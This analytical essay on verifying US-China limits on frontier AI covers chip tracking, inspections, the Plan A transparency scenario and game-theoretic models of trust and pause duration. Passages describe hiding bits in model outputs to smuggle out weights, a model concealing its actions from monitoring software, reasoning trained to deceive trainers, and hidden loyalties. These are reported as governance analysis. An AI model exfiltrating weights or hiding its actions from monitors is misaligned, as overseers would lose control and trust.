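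The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. Tiny rounding differences may change a model's answer slightly when someone runs it again, so the checkers have to tolerate small mismatches. A cheat could use this tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. A cluster with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

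Cankaya and colleagues present this as the worst case, in which every processor is busy and the owner controls every answer. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would close most of the gap, and DeepSeek has already published some.

Other failures have less to do with software. The gateway only stops people from sending large results out through the cables, so they can still do banned work inside the cluster. Someone could also carry a disk out of the building or send data by radio, so the system still needs guards and physical searches. Some valuable results are also very small, such as a secret military simulation that might take a month to run and produce an answer that fits in one sentence. Catching such a simulation would require extra monitoring inside the cluster.

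Inspecting large sites looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which may be why the MIRI draft lets the technical body require governments to gather their chips into fewer places.

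Cryptography could make these checks easier to accept. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. There is also support in China, where Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security institute at Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, not held only by developers. It is unclear whether such methods would hide enough to satisfy either country's armed forces.

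### Research that needs few chips

Chip controls leave a large gap, because much of the research that improves AI doesn't take many chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of those methods using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that much without telling an inspector, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small.

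Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers who want to improve on the best models need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. If they run the tests on a declared cluster, inspectors can review the training code for methods that nobody knew before the ban. Finding one would be good evidence of secret research. But a government with a large enough secret data centre could run its tests there and avoid the review.

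Otherwise, inspectors have to watch people. Scher lists 28 possible verification mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, watch for unexplained job changes, and offer rewards and asylum to people who report a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

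Informers are much more useful against large projects than small ones. If each staff member has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting the project, a team of 200 has an 87 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year (1 − 0.99^200). For a team of ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. People who work for a secretive state may be far less willing to talk, since they have more to fear and might not believe a foreign promise of asylum.

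Interviews and searches have weaknesses too. Scientists have never established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. A government that suspected a rival of hiding an AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to demand an inspection.

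Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would be easier to supervise, because everyone knows where they are. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could copy this. Scher also suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep most trade secrets from the inspectors. But the company might trick that system or show it only some of the code.

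All of this becomes harder if AI takes over the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so there would be almost nobody to interview or to inform on it. Supervisors could still scan what people ask AI systems to do on declared chips, but they would miss a capable model running on undeclared ones. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban as well.

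A ban could still slow research a great deal even if it didn't catch everyone. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level if the research became a crime, mostly because companies and investors would leave the field. If progress slowed in the same proportion, researchers at a tenth of the present effort would need ten years to make the efficiency gains they now make in one. That is probably too hopeful, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. A single discovery can also undo years of delay. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to around two years of normal progress.

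### What is ready

Governments could begin some of these checks almost at once, but most of those that would let AI companies keep working normally don't exist yet.

| Question | Usable now | Needs development | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Registers, factory records, satellite images, utility records, spies | Ways to find sites below about 10 megawatts | A well-disguised site, or many small ones |
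| Declared chips | Resident inspectors, cameras, cutting the power | Traffic gateways, exact reruns, secure chips | A small but valuable result |
| Research | Rewards for informers, interviews, signed statements by staff | Trustworthy AI review of code and of what users ask AI to do | A few people, or AI systems, with a handful of chips |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that they might be able to verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

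The gateway seems to need the least work of anything on the list. Nobody has tested it in hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Secure chips will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version able to resist a capable government would need two to five years of development. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they still expected development to take that long. Factories would then have to make the new chips, or engineers would have to refit the old ones.

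The United States and China would both need to trust the results of this work, which is a good reason to do some of it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation between the two countries. It suggests starting by turning broad safety goals into concrete claims that an outsider can check. For example, an inspector could check the claim "we ran these tests on this model before release", but not "our model is safe".

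Shih and colleagues divide the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Presumably, oversight covers audits and interviews, proof covers hashes and reruns, and infrastructure covers features built into chips or data centres. They also discuss how the countries could develop verification tools that both trust, and they accept that some methods are more mature than others and that more testing is needed. Their approach is much less ambitious than the MIRI draft, but it requires far less of two governments that don't yet agree on any limit.

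The American think tank IFP has made similar suggestions. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical skills for verification together. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

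### Why imperfect checks may still deter

Verification can deter a government from cheating even if detection is uncertain, as long as the risk outweighs the likely gain. Let p be the chance that others catch it in time, G what it gains if they don't, and L what it loses if they do. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). A 50 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating if the loss is as large as the gain, and 25 per cent is enough if the loss is three times as large.

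Random checks can achieve this with fairly little effort. If the owner of a declared cluster misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record, and even 320 have a 27 per cent chance. The number of challenges needed doesn't depend on how many records there are. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the work is roughly what 100 chips could do, and a site with 100 chips would take ten months to reach even the MIRI limit.

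Several weak methods can also make detection likely when used together. Suppose satellites, power records, informers and spies each have a 20 per cent chance per year of exposing a hidden site. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent in a year (1 − 0.8^4) and 83 per cent in two. Real methods aren't fully independent, because a government that is good at deceiving spies is probably also good at hiding cooling towers. Even so, a government that cheats has to evade all of them, usually without knowing how well they work.

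Deterrence is weakest where a lead in AI would be most decisive. If a country would gain nine times as much by cheating undetected as it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection has to be at least 90 per cent to deter it, and a country that won outright might never face any penalty. Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty for this reason. His objection is strong if a small hidden site could produce superintelligence, but much weaker if the site would need four years to match the training of a model from 2025. How much confidence a government would want before signing also depends on how far it trusts its rival.

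Other governments also have to be willing to act on what inspectors find, because a government that expected only a diplomatic protest would have little to fear from being caught. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for measures to disrupt the project.

Detection must be fast as well as accurate. The same four methods would have about a 14 per cent chance of exposing a project that lasted only two months. But the cheat would first have to gather the chips and build the site. If that took two years, the chance that someone would notice before training began would be 83 per cent.

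## Transparency: what is shown, and to whom

A government can publish a great deal about its AI work without proving that it has disclosed all of it. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and a detailed account of how it trained the model. American officials can study both, but they can't tell from them whether another Chinese laboratory is training a larger model at an undeclared site.

A government can also prove that it is keeping a rule while revealing almost nothing else. If two countries agreed to stop all large-scale AI research, chip declarations and physical inspections could enforce the ban without either side sharing its algorithms, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a paper by the AI Futures Project. Inspectors could confirm that the other country's computers were switched off without learning how it builds AI.

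### Regulators, rivals and the public

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The company's own government has the most power to respond, because it can delay the release, demand the training records and fine the company for refusing. But government officials may not understand the records, and the people best able to explain them work for the company.

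A rival government can't order the company to do anything. It can check its own country's models for the same fault, offer to restrict its own companies in return for a delay, or threaten sabotage. It might also learn how to build a better model, or decide that it is falling behind and speed up its own AI development.

Information released to the public reaches outside scientists, who can repeat the company's tests and find mistakes in its explanation. It also reaches voters, journalists and judges, who can put pressure on a government that ignores the problem. But criminals and every foreign government can see it too, so officials can't tell the public something without telling their rivals.

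What the company shows matters as much as who sees it. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short run, because more people could use new results sooner, and would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself. He worried most that if everyone could copy the leader's methods, the race would become closer and the leader could no longer pause for safety without losing its lead. He therefore favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could help with a project's safety work and monitor its plans and goals.

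Publishing only the safe parts of AI research is hard in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research, but it also makes the model a better product and possibly a better weapon.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes much further than Bostrom. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China publish nearly all their AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, the group expects superintelligence in about 2030. It recommends the plan but puts the chance that governments will do anything like it at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to the notes to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

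Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the main stages:

1. Agreement, in the late 2020s. After several alarming advances in AI, an American president proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to declared data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
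2. Growth, from the early 2030s. Companies train better models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips.
3. A pause, in the mid-2030s. Development stops at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs work in guarded data centres, many of them on how to make a more capable AI safe, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
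4. A restart, around 2040. Once people are very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, they give them the final say over nuclear weapons and a few other dangerous things. Politicians still make ordinary policy. The AIs then begin work on superintelligence.

The economy would still change quickly during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that, in the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

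In the scenario, each country regulates its own companies and everyone can see what the others are doing, but there is no world regulator. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes the scenario's example of how this might work. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators are alarmed because they test models before release, and this one could gain new abilities afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

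The essay objects that this deal is incomplete because it has no procedure for settling disputes. Two governments that can wreck each other's economies would want to know how they will settle disputes before they sign. One of the plan's authors replied that muddling through would still go better with open research than without it. That seems true, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. A procedure may be easier to add than the essay suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union handled complaints about their 1972 arms agreements in a standing commission where neither could outvote the other. Kokotajlo has something similar in mind, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, like the staffs of the wartime allies.

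### What everyone would see

Under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, most data centres would only run approved models for customers. Companies would train and test new models in separate data centres for research, under American and Chinese monitoring.

Each research centre would keep two internal databases. One would hold the model weights and some of the training data, and nobody, including the company's own staff, could look at it directly. The other would hold everything else, such as code, experimental results and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and any material that left the building would also go into a free public archive. Anyone could also rent chips in the centre and run experiments on half-trained models, as the company's researchers do.

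To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, the centre would release only about one megabyte of data a second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. That limit isn't enough by itself, because a thief who could use the whole channel could send out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days (10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes a second = 10^6 seconds). The public archive should help, because the thief would have to hide the stolen weights in material that anyone can examine.

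Customers' conversations are meant to stay out of the archive, but the plan would not always keep them from governments. The critical essay points out that only older, weaker models could run with a full guarantee that nobody stores the conversation, and only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. If most business and politics eventually runs through AI, governments could watch nearly all of it. A reply to the essay says the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. Governments might not choose that version, since many would like the power that the monitoring equipment would give them.

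### The case for showing everything

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has recently tried to assess AI companies without this kind of openness. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes how METR investigated the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would lose control of their models. METR had to plan its argument in advance and justify every question. It could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in a form that humans can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not, but it could not ask for a detailed description of their training process.

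Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knows of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When others saw it, they raised many points the group hadn't considered.

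With open research, outsiders would not need to know beforehand which facts will matter. Rules, even vague ones, would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they will not put "too much" training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model that learns to write what its trainers like to read may conceal what it is doing. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, but researchers at rival companies could see what a company was doing and object straight away. Hidden loyalties would be harder to train into a model for the same reason.

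The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. A company might now invent a dangerous but powerful training method because a competitor will if it doesn't. It would gain little if it had to share the method at once. However, people also do research for prestige, which scientists get by publishing. A commenter on the project's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted this point and now thinks slowing new methods has to depend mostly on regulation.

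Total transparency might also discourage some safety research, since a company that studied its model's misbehaviour would have to publish the embarrassing results. Cotra expects it to be politically very difficult, because it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She thinks governments will probably settle for outside auditors with limited access.

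### Whether a secret project could catch up

A cheat would learn methods from everything the others publish, but the plan relies on the fact that it couldn't get chips that way. The plan estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The declared data centres would keep growing in the meantime.

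A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the same group, quotes a more detailed estimate. It says with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. In a reply to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives such a project roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

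A rough calculation shows how these estimates depend on leaks. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, as they do now, and a secret project learns only what leaks. If a share f of this progress leaks, the project becomes 3^f times more efficient each year and makes up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in ln 30 / (f × ln 3) years. The table applies this formula to the AI Futures Project's own very rough guesses about leaks.

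| Policy | Who sees new research | Share that leaks | Years to make up the shortage | Years if regulators halve the pace of new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Everyone | 67% | 5 | 9 |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and auditors at a guarded site; others get edited reports | 47% | 7 | 13 |
| Algorithmic security | Staff and auditors who can't leave the site or send messages out | 14% | 22 | 44 |
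| No large-scale research | Nobody, as there is none | None | Never, by copying | Never, by copying |

A project that made up the shortage would only reach the level the leading companies had at the time of the deal. The table is too pessimistic because the project would still have to build something much better. But the table also ignores the project's own discoveries, and the project could be larger than the authors expect. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, investigators today might fail to account for about 5 per cent of frontier chips. A project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power instead of a thirtieth would catch up in about three years under total transparency.

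On these numbers, keeping research from the public would gain only about two years if researchers could still go home and talk about it. Total transparency therefore looks better than it did at first. The pace of new methods matters more, and it is doubtful how far regulators could slow it. One commenter on the announcement doubts they could slow progress by more than half. The commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has also become smarter, but by the time an overworked American agency complains, several other companies have copied the method.

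Using banned methods might be a worse form of cheating than hiding chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that companies would have to publish even the methods that governments then banned as too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once in its largest data centres.

### Everyone else learns too

Publishing research also helps criminals and countries that signed no agreement. This spread is partly intentional. Plan A aims for many companies in many countries to reach the frontier, so that no government or company can dominate the rest. In this respect it seeks a multipolar outcome, and the usual complaint that openness gives away a lead misses the plan's purpose.

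A published method might need so few chips that criminals could use it to improve one of the capable open models that already exist, even if nobody released another. One commenter wants penalties for sharing advanced research, like those that governments impose for sharing some military technology. One of the plan's authors replied that such penalties would make it harder for people to judge AI risks, but was open to them if the drawbacks could be managed.

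A less drastic option is for regulators to steer companies towards methods that work only with huge numbers of chips or on special hardware, so that publishing them would help a small group much less. This would not protect against the discovery of a method that needs little computing power. Alexander accepts that no agreement of this kind could last once people can train dangerous AI on the computers in an ordinary university, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish by 2040.

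### Undoing the growth

If the deal collapsed in the 2030s, the two countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A process that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365 / 5^2 ≈ 15 days) and less than a day in 2040 (365 / 5^4 ≈ 0.6 days).

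The plan's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. If either country broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the buildings. Chip factories and robots would also have to be easy to destroy, because a country that kept them could soon replace everything else.

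This resembles the threats to data centres in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that each government would deliberately make its own property vulnerable. Davidson's main doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops both sides from striking, but here it would also discourage China from striking after the United States had cheated, since China would lose its own data centres and much of its economy. If China hesitated for a few days, that could be enough for the United States to win.

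He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the delay, but a single false alarm could then destroy most of two economies, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting this. His other suggestion, to stop building chips and let methods improve slowly, seems better. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but it would be very hard for them to destroy data centres that people had come to depend on. However, methods leak more easily than chips, so this approach would help secret projects more. One of the plan's authors counts a version of it among about five serious competitors to Plan A.

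### A rival that signs to slow the leader

China might accept the deal only to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. As long as inspections work, this motive does little harm, because China would have to slow down too. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American progress, so they would slow down even if only the United States did.

The risk is that China could leave the plan after catching up. Davidson reports that by 2040 the plan gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's computing and China 20 per cent, with the rest spread among other countries. China would also have all the published methods. He thinks China could quite plausibly win from that position, given its industrial strength, and that its victory could lead to a global dictatorship.

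If the countries destroyed each other's data centres, each would still have a protected reserve of chips in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The United States would have about ten times as much computing as China, so it would regain its lead in chips but not in methods. A Chinese government that planned to cheat would have to bet that Washington wouldn't carry out its threat, the part of the plan Davidson trusts least.

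This matters because the authors see about a 50 per cent chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. While the limits hold, the leader doesn't need a lead to stop for safety, because everyone else has to stop too. If the limits fail, openness will have produced the close race that Bostrom feared. That risk is still worth accepting for someone who thinks, as Kokotajlo does, that today's AI companies will probably lose control of their systems, but not for someone who thinks the control problem is manageable and fears China more.

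### Showing one fact at a time

A government could instead show a rival only the fact the rival needs, an approach researchers call structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, describes systems that control who learns what and for which purpose, and that provide a way to verify the answer.

Suppose China wants to know whether an American company kept a training run below an agreed limit. The company could prove whether it had, without revealing the model's design, by using cryptographic methods already proposed for checking declared chips. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the company's records were genuine and complete, because even a secure calculation can give a false answer if the records are false.

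A series of truthful yes-or-no answers can reveal too much. If the limit were 10^26 operations and China could ask whether the run exceeded any number it liked, about ten well-chosen questions would reveal the run's size to within a tenth of one per cent of the limit (2^10 = 1,024). The two governments would therefore have to agree on a short list of questions in advance.

Structured transparency therefore suits an agreement whose rules everyone already understands. It would have done little for METR, which had to choose its questions before it knew what was wrong. A government could reasonably show rivals single facts while giving trusted scientists at home much wider access, so that the scientists could work out which facts the rivals should ask about next.

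### What governments can find out from their own companies

A government needs information about AI systems before it can share any, and in the United States the clearest duties to disclose it come from a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

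The definition of an incident is narrow. A company must report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, although a government negotiating with a rival would want to know about any such theft. The Hugging Face attack might not have counted either, since it injured nobody. California may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the location of their large computing clusters to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

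The European Union learns about some models earlier. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. It must also report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives it five days to report a serious security breach. China makes companies register the algorithms behind public chatbots and assess their security, but its 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover models that a company never offers to the public. If an American official asked about such a model through the new US–China incident channel, Chinese officials might not know the answer.

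Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests early steps including chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that companies use at least 80 per cent of their computing to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research. To enforce the last rule, a regulator would have to know how many chips each company has and what the chips are used for. California's law doesn't require companies to report either fact.

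## Trust between rival governments

Inspections and published research help an agreement only if they change what each government expects the other to do. Trust here means one government's estimate of how likely the other is to restrain itself. American officials could dislike almost everything about the Chinese government and still think it 90 per cent likely to stop training larger models, because they have watched its data centres and believe it fears losing control of AI as much as they do.

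### Two games

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each country prefers mutual restraint to everything else, even to being the only one that races, but it will race if it expects the other to. People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Trust can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that was certain of the other's restraint would take advantage of it.

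Their example has these payoffs for two countries, A and B:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table makes sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first, which is not the usual order. In the usual order, a player who held back while the other raced would do better than the one racing, and there would be no dilemma.

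Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A country that alone switched to racing would see its payoff drop from 10 to 2, and a country that alone stopped racing would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Which outcome occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Let p be A's trust in B. If A restrains, it can expect 10p. If A races, it can expect 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is better when 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9, so A needs only about 11 per cent trust.

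This threshold is very low, but it depends heavily on T, the payoff to a government that races while the other restrains. A should restrain when 10p > Tp + (1 − p), or p > 1/(11 − T). With T = 9, p must exceed 50 per cent. With T = 10, A is indifferent even if it is certain that B will restrain. Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and A should race however much it trusts B.

The payoff for being left behind matters as well:

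| Lone racer gets | Lone restrainer gets | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −9 | 56% |
| 9 | −9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | 0 or −9 | No amount is enough |

In the third row, A has little to gain by winning alone, but stopping alone would hurt it so much that it still needs better than even odds that its rival will stop too. A government can therefore race out of fear without wanting to dominate anyone.

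Hawks and their critics disagree mostly about the payoffs for a government that races alone and for one that restrains itself alone. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to dominate the world and thinks a careful leader could stay in control of its AI, so he would give the lone racer a high payoff and the lone restrainer a terrible one. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer a payoff of only 2 because they expect war, loss of control or a coup at home to spoil most victories. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a lone racer gains less than Aschenbrenner thinks and a nuclear-armed restrainer loses less, which strengthens the case for restraint.

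The payoff of 10 for mutual restraint is also debatable. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases and make everyone much richer would see a long pause as a serious loss. If mutual restraint is worth only 5 and Katzke and Futerman's other payoffs stay the same, the trust needed rises from 11 to 25 per cent.

Nobody can measure these payoffs, and the two governments may see them differently. If Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would race even against a partner it fully trusted, Washington's trust can't be higher than 60 per cent. Trust of 60 per cent would be enough for the first three rows of the table but not the fourth.

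### How trust could grow

Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might be enough for both governments to show that they are reliably rational, since each would then know that the other had no reason to break the agreement. This seems too hopeful, because a rational country in a trust dilemma races if it expects its rival to race. A government that knows its rival is rational therefore can't predict what the rival will do unless it also knows what the rival expects.

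Inspections are better evidence. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is complying with a treaty, and an inspection would expose cheating 60 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, that estimate should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 52 per cent. A second clean inspection would raise it to about 73 per cent, if its chance of missing cheating is independent of the first. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself in roughly this way once countries see each other observing a treaty.

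But a clean record is weaker evidence about a country that might be waiting for a better moment to cheat. A government could try to rule out cheating later by binding itself, for example with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic penalty would deter a state that thought its survival was at stake. Inspections let each side stop restraining itself once the other does, without changing what either would gain or lose by cheating. This helps only if the honest side discovers the cheating while it still has time to respond.

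### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time there would be. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would gain by advancing secretly while the other paused. Gan uses it to examine when inspections could make both countries keep to a pause voluntarily.

The leader is six months ahead, but the follower would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. In a simple example, the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and copies about 13 per cent of the remaining gap. At first it gains nearly 17 points a month, and at that rate 100 points is about six months of progress. It gains only 10 points a month when the gap is down to 50, and fewer than 5 when the gap is down to 10. Closing the whole gap takes about a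 year.

The twelve months are an assumption of the model. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated that they imply copying accounts for about four fifths of the follower's initial progress. A follower that did all its own research would need only six months to catch up.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats late in the pause has to close the same gap as one that cheats early, but it has far more chips.

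| Month of the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Anyone who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change in the gap between them.

In Gan's main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own development and both get 1. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a country should comply when 2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2, which means q must be at least 32 per cent.

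As the time to respond shrinks, keeping q at 32 per cent takes more inspection. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up before it ended. If both countries instead commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement can last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible. If the honest country needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement can last only until month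 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

Near-equal rivals need more monitoring. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could not start an agreement at the original cost of inspections, but they could at half that cost. A balance between equals leaves both sides the least time to react, though it may look like the fairest basis for a pause.

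All these dates depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control. The main example also assumes the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats. If the leader's secret projects also speed up as it adds chips, the last date could be month 12.4. The model treats any overtaking as decisive, though in its own simulation a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the top level first.

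A government might also want much more than deterrence, because with a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that did cheat would still succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, over three times what it gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart can also fail, because the danger that makes a pause attractive also makes a threat to race less believable. On the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, a race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and an agreement at the original cost can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

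If Katzke and Futerman are right that countries prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, governments would not be tempted to cheat, and much of Gan's problem disappears. They would still want inspections for reassurance, and their time to react would still shrink every month. Limiting new chips as well as new models could slow that decline, since in Gan's model the time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Chip limits would matter a great deal for Plan A, whose five-year pause would run far past all of Gan's dates.

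### Making a leader's promises believable

A rival may also want to know what the leader would do with superintelligence if it built it first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Countries that were convinced would have less reason to attack American data centres before the United States gained that advantage. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference needs the same kind of credibility.

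Patell and Guest also worry that a dominant country could break its promises without consequences. They add that even if the president who made the promise was sincere, the next one might not be, or the same president might change with so much power within reach.

Spending money to show goodwill doesn't solve either problem. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 50 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A peaceful government might spend 8 on reassuring China, but an aggressive one would be willing to spend 8 too, since it has even more to gain from being left alone. China can therefore learn little about American intentions from a gesture that costs the United States the same amount whatever it does later.

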